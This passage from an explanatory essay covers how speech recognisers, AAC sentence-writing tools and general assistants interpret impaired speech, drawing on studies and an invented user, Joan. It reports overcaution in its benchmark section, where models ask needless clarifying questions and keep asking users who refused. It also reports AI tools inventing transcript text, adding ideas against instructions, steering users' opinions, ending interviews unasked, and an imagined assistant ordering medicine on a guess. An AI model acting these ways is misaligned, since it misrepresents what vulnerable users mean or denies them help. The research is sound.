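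Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed how Whisper's decoder works. They compared its internal activity on sounds that made it invent text with its activity on sounds for which it had correctly written nothing. Whenever Whisper gave at least a 5% probability that nobody was speaking, they subtracted the pattern that distinguished the two. This cut the rate of invented text on the same recordings from 44% to 8%. It also raised the error rate on clear, read speech from 4.1% to 6.2%, and Whisper now rejected about 3% of those speech recordings as silence. Both problems might well be worse for slurred or halting speech, which they did not test.

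Retraining for verbatim transcripts has helped too. Wagner and colleagues trained Whisper to keep fillers and to write nothing when given pure noise. Their model, CrisperWhisper, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues identified, though it got stuck in repetitive loops on 10 of them. On the difficult earnings calls, it still invented text in 21% of clips, the lowest rate of the seven recognisers.

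In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) retrained Whisper on the speech of people with dementia. For the medium-sized model, the word error rate fell from 39% to 24%, and the share of "uh" and "um" that it kept rose from 4% to 70%. But the retrained model also used the surrounding words to guess at speech that human transcribers had marked as unintelligible. The researchers call this beneficial, and it could be if the software offered each guess as a possible interpretation. If the transcript doesn't mark the guesses, readers can't tell them from what the person said.

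### Marking doubt and keeping the recording

Software could mark doubtful words, but identifying them is difficult. The best detector in the earnings-call study caught 58% of the Whisper transcripts that contained invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Comparing repeated runs is unreliable here as well. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) tested speech models on questions that the recording didn't answer. Differences between repeated answers identified made-up answers no better than chance, while a probe of the model's internal activity did better. Telling models that they may say "I don't know" is a crude fix because it also makes them refuse questions that the recording does answer.

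Even an imperfect warning is useful if someone can follow it up. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful passages and flagging them for a person to review. Cohn and colleagues suggest letting users and carers correct transcripts, and giving people longer to finish speaking. The user should get the first chance to correct the transcript, because a carer working from memory may replace the software's guess with her own. Ideally the text should be read aloud to the user, since aphasia can make it hard to spot a wrong word on a screen.

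For that reason, whoever reviews the text needs the recording. Mei and colleagues cite a report that Nabla, a medical transcription tool based on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. If a clinic deletes the audio, a doctor who later finds an unfamiliar drug in the notes can't check whether the patient mentioned it. Listening again won't always settle the question. In the earnings-call study, the final reviewer marked 14% of examples as inaudible. A reviewer of impaired speech should also be free to write "unclear". Recordings of medical visits are sensitive, so the clinic would need the patient's permission to keep them and a date for deleting them.

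## AI tools that write the user's sentences

Some augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) software deliberately adds sentences to a user's words, which would be a mistake in a speech recogniser. It is meant for people who have only a few words or who type very slowly. AAC covers the boards, devices and programs that supplement or replace speech. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary speech, at over 150 words a minute, with text-based AAC, which can be as slow as two. At that speed, a twelve-word answer takes six minutes, and the other person has probably changed the subject by then.

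### From keywords to a sentence

Older AAC software predicts the next letter or word from the ones before it. Newer software can use a large language model to write the whole sentence. It sends the model an instruction, such as "write three short sentences this person might want to say", with any clues it has, which may include keywords from the user, a photograph, or a transcript of what the other person just asked. The model predicts likely words from these clues, much as Whisper's decoder does from sound. The user picks a sentence, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

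The clues don't have to come from the user. If a friend asks "What did you do at the weekend?" and the latest photo on the user's phone shows a beach, the model can offer "I went to the beach with my family" before the user has done anything. That sentence may be true, but it is based entirely on prior expectation, like the wife's view of the dog walk before her husband has spoken.

In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried out a keyword tool with people who have aphasia. One woman wanted to ask a colleague about buying a ticket, and gave the keywords "employee, date, theater". The tool suggested the first two sentences below. The third is invented, and is roughly what she wanted.

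| Candidate sentence | What came from her | What came from the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?" | The employee, the theatre, and that a date matters | Work shifts, and the choice of today |
| "Do you need help finding the nearest movie theater location?" | The theatre | Films, an offer of help, and the idea that the listener is lost |
| "Can I buy a ticket for this date at the theater?" | The date and the theatre | Buying, and the ticket |

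The third sentence is right, even though the model would have supplied its whole point. Counting the added words therefore can't show whether a suggestion is good, and only the woman can say whether it is.

The user gives the tool keywords for who, what, when and where. She had entered all but the "what", which was the ticket, perhaps because she couldn't find that word. A trained partner like Ruth might have noticed the gap and written a list of things people do at theatres, whereas the tool immediately produced full sentences. It ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably suggest tickets sooner, because people usually want tickets from a theatre. But it might then offer three sentences about tickets to a woman who had left her coat there.

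### Four prototypes for people with aphasia

Eleven people with aphasia took part in Mao and colleagues' study. In the first of its two phases, the researchers interviewed seven of them about what made talking hard and what they wanted from AI. One man said that when he repeatedly failed to explain himself, he would give up or agree with the other person, even if that wasn't what he meant. A woman said she felt guilty about saying "Monday" when she meant "Wednesday". Another participant wanted AI to be an "assistive tool, not a directive tool".

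The team then built four prototypes and tried them with eight people, four of whom had also given interviews. Each person attended two one-hour video calls.

| Prototype | What the user supplies | What the software does | What the user checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check a word | A word or short note | Draws a picture of it | Whether the picture shows what they meant |
| Build a sentence | A purpose (request, question or fact) and two to four keywords | Writes three sentences | Which sentence fits |
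| Correct a sentence | A sentence with errors or gaps | Highlights doubtful words and offers three replacements for each | Each replacement |
| Tell a story | A topic, photos and answers to a chatbot | Writes a summary of the event | The finished summary |

The picture check sensibly outputs the original note if the user accepts the picture, so any details that the image generator invented stay out of the message. If the user rejects the picture, the software offers three alternative words, each with its own picture. One woman said "Sunday" and got a picture of an ice-cream sundae. Someone with aphasia might easily overlook the difference in spelling, but the picture makes the error easier to notice. The woman found the extra steps tiring but necessary.

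Some pictures were also wrong even though the software had the right words. A request for "soup" produced a book labelled "noun", and a note about Sunday brunch at a restaurant produced a picnic in a meadow. So when a user rejects a picture, the software can't determine whether the word was wrong or only the drawing. One woman rejected a good picture of a sandwich because she wanted a veggie sandwich, and the software then offered her "Sandwich, Wrap, and Burger". A man said "sheet", knew it was wrong, and was offered "seat", "blanket" and "pillow". After five minutes of trying to check the word, he still hadn't found the right one. Participants mostly preferred to use the pictures as reminders, or to show a listener what they were talking about.

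The keyword tool was popular. A man who usually speaks in single words called its output "Beautiful", and several people liked having more than one sentence to choose from. One woman used it to invite her sister to play board games and said she would have asked the same questions it suggested. But participants often found the sentences too complex, even with a limit of ten words.

The most worrying mistakes were fluent ones. A woman typed a misspelled note thanking her friend Michelle for treating her to dinner, and the sentence-correcting tool turned it into "Michelle thank you at the diner last night", which is close enough to pass at a glance but leaves out that Michelle treated her. A man using the storytelling tool said "I go to London for to eat", and it produced a summary about celebrating Eid, the Muslim festival. He noticed, and a second attempt mentioned the sushi he had enjoyed.

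Another man, with severe aphasia, gave the same tool fragments about a statue of Mary, pictures, candles and praying. It wrote that he had enjoyed a moment at Notre Dame University and that this was a memorable part of the visit. He was pleased, and said that he had been "messing up" and the tool had helped him organise it. The statue, candles and praying certainly came from him. He may have mentioned the university earlier in the chat, and he may well have found the visit memorable, but language models also tend to call any outing memorable. His approval was the only check on the tool's wording, and he had reported that he could read only some phrases.

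Mao and colleagues collected ratings and comments but had no separate record of what each person meant, so their study cannot show how often an approved sentence was correct. The researchers also operated the software while participants watched, which they acknowledge may have made the feedback too favourable.

### A model trained on one man's messages

A language model that knows the user well ought to guess better, as a wife guesses better than a hospital nurse. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, tested this on himself. He lost his speech to a neuromotor disease as a teenager, and he talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) describes how he saved everything he typed in face-to-face conversation for seven months, 19,764 messages in all. He and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on these messages,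 and he used it daily from June to August 2025.

They split each training message after every word so that the model learned to finish his sentences from any point. While he typed, its suggestion appeared in pale text after his last word. He could accept all of it or only the first few words, or ignore it and keep typing.

He accepted the model's suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%). The accepted text averaged 7.5 words, so if his messages were as long as before, the model wrote about 2% of his words. He averaged 42 words a minute with suggestions and 31 without, but the speeds varied greatly, and the researchers call the gain marginal.

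In some conversations, the suggestions helped him more than those averages indicate. At a meeting in a technology company's research lab, he accepted 74 words of suggestions about his own work and felt that they made him "shine". The model mixed Spanish and English as he does, and once supplied 17 words of a 25-word message to a new Venezuelan acquaintance. But when he was helping a friend fix some code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted only two, which added five words in total.

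The model was instructed not to introduce new ideas, but it did. When Weinberg described another researcher's study, it added a clause about analysing the themes in the responses. He accepted the clause because it was accurate and helpful, "despite not being something that I initially intended to say". Over the three months, he noticed it pulling conversations towards familiar topics and phrases. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic or chatting about the weekend.

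The model learned from messages that were politer than the way Weinberg talks with his friends. Because he knew the app was saving his words, he swore less and made fewer dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then removed 269 messages with a filter for offensive language.

Friends who read his screen as he typed sometimes took the pale text for his own words before he had accepted it. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." That doubt harms him even when every word is his. Frisch and colleagues also warn that partners may come to believe the AI controls the message. A friend who suspects this may stop taking his replies seriously. He would then be under-interpreted because of a tool he hardly uses.

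### Bradford Smith and Grok

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant lets him move a computer cursor. He answered questions from the public on X, Musk's social network, in a thread that began "I am typing this with my brain." One reply included the line "my cursor acted like a drunk mouse," about the early days with the implant, and a comparison between learning to control the cursor and riding a bike.

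Smith typed some text and had Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, expand it into full answers. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith told *MIT Technology Review*, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Smith also gave an example in which the content wasn't his. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, the AI offered several replies, and Smith picked one suggesting "a bouquet of carrots" because he thought the idea was creative and funny.

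The carrot suggestion seems harmless. The friend wanted a good idea, and it hardly matters whether it came from Smith or Grok. The reply about the cursor is different, because people had asked what having the implant was like, and only Smith could know. He presumably checked that Grok's answer was broadly true, but a reader can't tell whether Smith or Grok came up with the drunk mouse comparison, or whether Smith would have sounded so enthusiastic in his own words. Tangermann also raises the possibility that Musk, who controls the implant company, the chatbot and the network, could influence the answers. Nothing in the case suggests that he did, but a user might reasonably prefer to describe the implant with a chatbot that Musk doesn't control.

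Neuralink has since built Grok into the implant's interface, as Гоменюк reported in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (2026), a Russian news item. The setup Smith arranged for himself may therefore become the usual way to use the device.

Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told *MIT Technology Review* that there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, by Klein, Kinsella and colleagues, examines the views of people facing the loss of speech. It draws on interviews with 15 people with neurodegenerative diseases and 51 written surveys about six imagined situations involving brain–computer interfaces with language models built from a person's own words and phrases. People's preferences depended on their experience of the disease, and they cared about their identity, their privacy,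 and whether such a model would help or harm their relationships.

Those situations were hypothetical, and people may feel differently once a sentence takes them six minutes. But people who already use AAC also disagree with one another. In an earlier study that Weinberg and colleagues describe, some were willing to give up a degree of authorship to answer quickly, while others worried about authenticity. A device should therefore let each user decide. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* suggests that people with speech implants could set how much the language model influences their sentences. Smith might choose more influence for strangers on X and less for his family.

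### Does choosing a sentence make it yours?

Smith's defence is that he endorsed the words. People often use words that someone else wrote. A politician reads out a speechwriter's lines, and a man who can't think what to write to a bereaved friend buys a card with a verse in it. People still regard the condolences as his. On this view, a sentence belongs to the person who understood it, could have refused it and chose to send it.

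This is a good account of responsibility, and it's fair to hold Smith to what he posts. Authorship is separate because it depends on whose knowledge and choices determined the content. Other research that Weinberg and colleagues cite found that people often don't feel they own text an AI has written, yet still name themselves as its author. They felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text, and training the AI on their own style didn't solve the problem. Smith was careful to say that he was responsible for the content and that AI had done the drafting.

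A user's approval of a sentence also shows that he meant it only if he would have rejected a wrong one. Suppose a tool offers a man 100 lists of sentences, and 70 of them include what he wants to say. He always picks that sentence when it's there. The other 30 lists contain nothing he meant. If he rejects 27 of those, he speaks 73 sentences and 70 of them are right, or 96%. If he rejects only 3, he speaks 97 sentences that sound just as fluent to his listeners, but only 72% are right.

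How often a user rejects a bad list of suggestions will depend partly on how much effort it takes to type a replacement. Someone who types two words a minute needs four minutes to replace a suggestion with eight words of their own. Weinberg, who types 31 words a minute, needs about 15 seconds. That he ignores almost every suggestion is therefore encouraging in his case, but it is weak evidence about people who select letters with their eyes or a single switch. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept longer predictions, and suggest that software could offer more of them as users tire. This would save effort, but the software would supply the most words when users are least likely to object. It could instead offer tired users shorter sentences, or a button that says "I'll answer later".

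### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Suggestions can also change what a person wants to say. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments, including one by Jakesch's group in 2023, in which AI assistants that favoured one opinion influenced what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. It also reports that Abdulhai's group found that AI writing assistants systematically shift the meaning of a user's text towards more conventional positions. In 2025 Agarwal's group found that AI suggestions made people's writing more Western in style and less culturally distinctive.

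This research comes from outside AAC and concerns people who can usually write their own sentences with little trouble. The suggestions' influence is presumably stronger on someone who needs four minutes to disagree with the machine. It is also hard to detect. Frisch and colleagues propose having users review their logs and rate how accurate the AI's sentences were and how much control they kept. That would catch plain mistakes like the one about Eid. But if reading a suggestion has changed a user's opinion, they will sincerely agree with the AI's sentence when they review the log.

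People change each other's minds in conversation too, and nobody faults the woman who liked the tool's questions for her sister because "sometimes you can't come up with everything." A suggestion that gives someone a new idea does little harm if they have time to question it. It does more harm when the listener is relying on the answer as evidence of what the person already thought, as a doctor does when asking about an operation. For a question like that, the user should answer first, by pointing, typing a single word or choosing a picture, and see the drafted sentences only afterwards, so that the doctor can compare the two.

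### Users who can't easily check the words

Smith seems quite capable of judging what Grok writes, since he edits his own videos and found a joke about carrots funny. The main risks for someone like him are haste, fatigue and gradual steering by the AI, and he can complain about all three.

A person with aphasia may know exactly what they want to say but be unable to tell whether a sentence expresses it. The woman who wrote to Michelle would need to notice how "at" had changed her message. Reading the candidate sentences aloud helps only if the person understands speech better than text. Short sentences help more, and so does adding one detail at a time, as Ruth could have done with the jazz. Given "employee, date, theater", a tool might first show pictures of a ticket, a seat and a coat, with a fourth option for none of these, and only then write a sentence. This takes longer than offering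 three finished sentences, but probably less time than a conversation with a colleague based on a misunderstood message. Familiar partners can also help. Frisch and colleagues mention systems in which a partner suggests words and the user makes the final choice.

A person with dementia may no longer have the original intention to compare with a suggested sentence. Suppose Elsie says "not there" and a tablet offers "I'd like to eat in my room", "I want a different table" and "I'm not hungry". She might tap the first because it is at the top, or because it sounds reasonable. The tablet then reads it aloud in a clear, pleasant voice, and her carer has even less reason to doubt it than she had to doubt Elsie's yes. The carer could show the list again in a different order, but Elsie may pick the same sentence only because she recognises it from the first time.

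Little of the evidence from Weinberg's experiment applies to Elsie. Weinberg and his colleagues say their conclusions assume users who can read, have no cognitive impairment, and can review suggestions and accept only some. A tool that repeats "not there" and shows Elsie pictures of her room and the other tables would be safer than one that writes sentences for her.

Two tests could show whether a particular user's choices mean anything. The first is a message-passing test with film clips, like the one for couples, except that the user retells the clip with the tool, and the software mustn't have access to the clip either. Frisch and colleagues recommend similar tasks in which the user has to communicate a specific idea, and suggest including words that are hard to predict. Without such words, a tool that does well on a task like ordering coffee may only be predicting what people usually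 say.

The second adapts the noise-input test. In a practice session, with the user's agreement, the software would sometimes build its list of sentences from another person's keywords. A user who rejects nearly all of these lists is checking the sentences, so their choices deserve trust. If they pick a sentence from most of the lists, their choices aren't a reliable sign of what they mean, and the tool should go back to showing single words and pictures. The test takes a few minutes and could be repeated as a disease progresses, in case the user becomes less able to check the sentences.

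## A general-purpose assistant and a user with cognitive decline

Mao and colleagues designed their writing tools for people with aphasia and watched them try the tools. Companies build general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for everyone, and some can now send messages or place orders. A person whose memory or language is failing may use one at home, with no therapist or relative there to notice a misunderstanding.

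Joan, an invented user, is 81 and lives alone. She types "the blue ones ran out again, tell the man" into an assistant that can message her contacts and order from her pharmacy and a supermarket. Clearly, something blue has run out again and she wants a man to know. But the blue ones could be tablets, inhalers or recycling bags, and the man could be the pharmacist, her son or the caretaker of her building.

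### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, taking into account the person's deeper goals and the standards they wouldn't think to mention. It should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their wellbeing without being paternalistic. The document also treats excessive caution as a real risk, because failing to help usually has a downside for the user.

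Looking for the most plausible interpretation is sensible for most requests, and it is what the wife did when her husband said "walk dog". When a message is badly degraded, that interpretation comes mainly from the interpreter's prior expectations, and a model's expectations come largely from what other people have written. If most people who mention running out of "blue ones" mean tablets, recycling bags will seem an implausible reading of Joan's request, however often she makes it.

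OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The first is faithfulness to human intent, and the others include supporting people's ability to choose for themselves and taking care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what somebody wants.

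The previous edition (OpenAI, 2025) dealt directly with misunderstood instructions, giving the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions "as appropriate". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

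Treating Joan as a capable adult suggests acting on her message as written, while caring about her wellbeing suggests checking first. "As appropriate" doesn't specify how sure the assistant should be before it contacts the pharmacy, or whether a "yes" from Joan would be enough. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe enough for predictability to matter. A mistake in ordering medicine for someone who may be confused seems severe enough to justify a rule.

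Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Whether models ask or guess

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues, each starting with an ambiguous request such as "Help me write a report". Language models wrote the users' replies, which were of six kinds. At each turn, the model being tested had to either ask a question or answer. The correct choice was to answer if the user had supplied the missing detail or refused to, and to ask again if the reply was vague, off the subject, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the models and four kinds of user.

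| Model | Precise user (should answer) | User who refuses to clarify (should answer) | Vague user (should ask) | Contradictory user (should ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 14.5 | 95.5 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 40.7 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 96.6 | 72.9 | 36.5 | 42.4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, increasingly so as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third. The small Qwen model fell from 87% to 21%.

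The table suggests that some models have the opposite habit. Claude and Gemini did very well with vague users, but apparently because they asked nearly everyone another question, including people who had just given a precise answer. Qwen did well with precise users because it answered nearly everyone. A model that always asks will score perfectly on the cases where asking is right, just as a person who always says yes will confirm every correct guess.

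The users who refused to clarify are the most like Joan, though her reason would be different. If she can't remember what the tablets are called, she can't supply the name however often the assistant asks. When users refused, Gemini kept asking 85% of the time. Luo and colleagues also found that models wrote better questions when a plain fact was missing, such as a place or time, than when they had to work out an unstated purpose.

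These dialogues had at most three turns, and none of the simulated users had an impairment. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave quite differently. The test is still useful because it counts unnecessary questions as errors, which a test with only ambiguous messages can't do.

A model may also answer without asking because it has thought of only one meaning. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has no reason to ask which one the user means. Larger models in the study generally knew more of the possible answers to ambiguous questions, but even the best one fell well short of knowing them all.

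A model could not work out from general knowledge that the caretaker of Joan's building hands out blue bags. It could list sensible guesses, such as tablets, inhalers and ink cartridges, but they would all be wrong.

Tang and colleagues cite a study by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when the researchers asked them to, but in ordinary use answered it without asking for clarification. Developers could therefore have the model look for other meanings before it replies. In a similar method developed by Tang and colleagues, the model lists possible answers, rewrites the question to fit each one, answers every rewritten question several times, and keeps the answers that reliably recur. An assistant could use a method like this to draw up a short list of possible meanings for Joan, although the list would leave out any that depended on information the model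 didn't have.

### What happens when the user objects

A good guess that turns out wrong does little harm if the assistant drops it when Joan says "no, not them". *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how five models respond to objections, using about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. The models recognised between 18% and 45% of the unsolvable problems and mostly made up answers to the rest.

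The researchers then challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested a false answer, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?" GPT-4o kept 72% to 77% of its wrong answers, and Phi-4 kept 75% to 92%. A DeepSeek model changed its answers too easily, keeping only 57% to 69% of its correct answers to solvable problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable problems. When it had answered an unsolvable problem, it took the answer back in 34% to 46% of cases after a neutral challenge, but in only 13% when the user suggested 36 as the answer. It more often gave a new wrong answer instead.

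A sum has a correct answer whatever the user thinks, so a model that gets it right should not change its answer. But Joan is the authority on what she meant, and the assistant should nearly always accept her "no". (Some people say no when they mean yes, so if the "no" is surprising, the assistant could show her two pictures and let her tap one.) Maths scores are therefore a poor guide to how these models would treat her. Still, something like the suggested 36 could easily happen to Joan. If the assistant drops "tablets" and immediately proposes "inhalers", she has a new suggestion to agree with and is no nearer to saying "bags".

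### Trials with people who have cognitive decline

*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a voice assistant with 30 patients at a memory clinic in an American city. Eighteen brought a relative or other companion. Before each patient saw a specialist, the assistant, which ran on Claude 3.5, asked about roughly 30 topics, such as memory, falls and mood. It waited for five seconds of silence before speaking, or ten after a question that needed a longer answer.

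The researchers had begun with yes/no questions. The first five people mostly gave very short answers, so the team rewrote the script to start with open questions and left those five out of the results.

Half of the 30 participants talked to a version that had the whole script from the start, and half to one that received a single topic at a time. Misunderstandings were fairly rare with both. When one occurred, the whole-script version tended to carry on with its next question, while the single-topic version more often corrected the misunderstanding. When the single-topic version asked one participant about driving, the participant said they had already discussed it. The assistant agreed and referred back to the tyre incident the participant had described. The whole-script version also tended to ask several questions in one turn. In one case it went straight from empathy to scams, without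 giving the participant a chance to answer about empathy.

Another Claude model did the scoring, and two people checked its work on five interviews. The two people agreed with each other on whether there had been a misunderstanding for 95.5% of the assistant's turns. Because misunderstandings were rare, most of that agreement would have happened by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The scorers also had only the transcript, so they would have missed any case where the assistant took a patient's words in a reasonable but wrong way and the patient didn't object.

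Seven of the 30 interviews ended early because the assistant mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. This over-interpretation took effect before the patients could prevent it. Asking "Would you like to stop now?" would have taken a few seconds. Two others ended because the patients had had enough after more than an hour.

The assistant did well at its main task. It detected 83.5% of the symptoms that were present, according to its own interview and the specialist's combined, and nobody reported a symptom to it that they later denied to the specialist. This is mildly reassuring about acquiescence, because people who say yes to everything should report false symptoms, but they might also say yes to the specialist. Most of the 19 people who filled in a questionnaire were positive about the assistant. One felt that it had "understood my information more than most doctors",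 although people are poor judges of whether they have been understood.

Even a clear "yeah" can be hard to interpret. *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) labelled 8,250 utterances from 33 real assessments of memory and thinking, using 56 categories for what the speaker was doing. The best model chose the right category 48% of the time. Models could usually tell a question from a statement but had trouble with finer distinctions.

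People had trouble with them too, for example in telling an acknowledgement ("I heard you") from an acceptance ("yes, do that"). When Joan types "yeah" after "Shall I order more tablets?", she could mean either. The three labellers agreed much better about when someone was saying no. Joan's "no" may therefore be the more useful answer, as Elsie's was.

### Three replies to Joan

In one bad reply, the assistant tells Joan that it has let her pharmacist know she is out of her blue blood pressure tablets and has ordered more for tomorrow. The reply is quick, friendly and well written. But if she meant the recycling bags, she now has a second box of tablets coming, her pharmacist may think she is taking too many, and the caretaker hasn't heard from her. She may well thank the assistant, because it said it had told the man.

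In another bad reply, the assistant avoids this mistake but hands all the work back to Joan. It asks for the name of the product, the strength or size, how many she needs, who the man is, whether to phone or write to him, and how soon. Each question is reasonable by itself, but if Joan could answer them, she would probably have written a clearer message. She reads as far as the second question and types "never mind", and nobody passes on her message about the bags until the caretaker happens to call.

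In a better reply, the assistant begins with her own words, "The blue ones ran out again, and you want me to tell the man." It then asks one question, "Which blue ones?", above three large buttons. Two have pictures and are labelled "Tablets" and "Bags for recycling", and the third is labelled "Something else". Joan taps the bags. The assistant then asks who the man is and offers Alan the caretaker, her son Peter and "Someone else". She taps Alan.

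The assistant now has enough to act on, so it sends Alan a message reading "Joan says the blue ones have run out again. She picked 'bags for recycling' from a list." It shows Joan the message with a button labelled "That's wrong". It doesn't order any bags, because she only asked it to tell somebody. If the assistant is mistaken, Alan may still recognise what she meant from her original words. He might know that "the blue ones" are the light bulbs on her landing.

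This is close to what a trained conversation partner does with pen and paper. The assistant is at a disadvantage because it can't see Joan hesitate or look towards the kitchen, but it can ask for other evidence. If she taps "Something else", it could suggest that she hold the empty packet up to the camera. Showing the packet is easier than finding a word, and it doesn't depend on the assistant's guess.

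The "Something else" option matters most when the assistant's list is wrong. The assistant may have offered the bags because Joan had once asked about collection day. Without that clue, its two buttons might have been "Tablets" and "Inhalers". It should also vary the order of the buttons, in case she usually taps the first.

### When to act and when to ask

An assistant that asked about everything would be too tiresome to use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. It can ask when the expected harm of acting on its best guess is greater than the burden of the question. The expected harm is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the harm the mistake would do.

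Suppose the assistant is 85% sure that Joan means her tablets, and that asking her does 1 unit of harm by taking her time and annoying her. If it only adds tablets to a shopping list, a mistake might do 3 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which is less than 1, so it should add them and show her the list. If it orders a second supply of a drug that is dangerous in large doses, a mistake might do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 15, so it should ask.

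| Cost of a mistake | Expected loss from acting at 85% confidence | Confidence at which acting costs the same as asking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 100 | 15 | 99% |

People seem to follow a similar rule when mistakes are easy to undo. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from the building game Minecraft, in which one player describes a structure and another builds it. When the builder got an unclear instruction such as "the previous one", they usually placed a block straight away and then asked "like that?" The language models tested sometimes asked beforehand which block the other player meant, but they never acted first and then checked. Acting first suits a game where anybody can remove a block in a second, but it would be a bad way to order medicine. In the game, it is faster than asking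 beforehand, and the placed block gives the other player something definite to object to.

Showing the action helps only if Joan looks at it and can undo it. If she seldom reads what the assistant shows her, a mistake on the shopping list will still be there at the supermarket, and its penalty should be higher than 3.

The calculation also assumes that the 85% is accurate. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 85% of the time when it is 85% sure. If it is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss from the shopping list rises to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the model should have asked. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary messages may not be on garbled ones. To check, researchers could collect unclear messages from people with dementia or aphasia, establish with each person what they meant (from the empty packet, say), and compare the model's confidence with how often it was right.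 They would need to do this separately for different impairments, because the messages go wrong in different ways.

Another weakness of asking is that a "yes" may be weak evidence. If Joan is like Elsie and says yes to 95% of right guesses and 60% of wrong ones, her "yes" raises the assistant's confidence from 85% to only 90%, and the expected loss for the drug order is still 10. Even if she said yes to just 10% of wrong guesses, her "yes" would raise the confidence to 98% and leave an expected loss of nearly 2, more than the loss from asking another question.

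So the rule for asking should account for how many mistakes the question would catch. For the drug order, a yes/no question that catches 40% of them is worth about 0.4 × 15 = 6, so it is still worth asking. If Joan says yes to everything, the same question catches none and only annoys her and makes the assistant look careful. The three buttons should catch more mistakes because she can't just say yes, though she could still tap one without thinking.

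When no question is likely to make the assistant sure enough, it can choose a less risky action. It might pass Joan's exact words to the pharmacy and ask them to ring her. If she meant the bags, the mistake leads to one unnecessary phone call, and a pharmacist with her records can clear up any remaining confusion. This also reduces the risk of doing nothing, which the calculation has so far treated as harmless. If Joan has run out of heart tablets and doesn't answer the assistant's question, waiting for a reply could be the most dangerous choice. If she says that she needs an inhaler now and can't breathe, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance and leave the question of the man until later.

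### Tiring and patronising questions

People with cognitive decline already answer many questions, and many will resent a machine that checks everything they say. The rule reduces the number of questions by having the assistant ask only when a mistake would have serious consequences. A button marked "Something else" is no more insulting than the choices on a ticket machine, and the assistant can ask everyone in the same way, since people without an impairment send unclear messages too.

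The assistant should also limit how long it keeps trying to understand Joan. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research showing that people generally give up after one or two attempts to clear up a misunderstanding, while models generate more and more questions as the conversation continues. After two failed questions, the assistant could save Joan's words, offer to pass them on unchanged to somebody she knows, and stop asking.

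This reply is reasonable, but little evidence supports it. Breithaupt and colleagues' patients tolerated long interviews, but they had agreed to take part in research and were about to see a specialist. Somebody who wants bags may have much less patience. The studies of clarifying questions don't help either, because their users were simulated or unimpaired.

### Guessing that somebody is impaired

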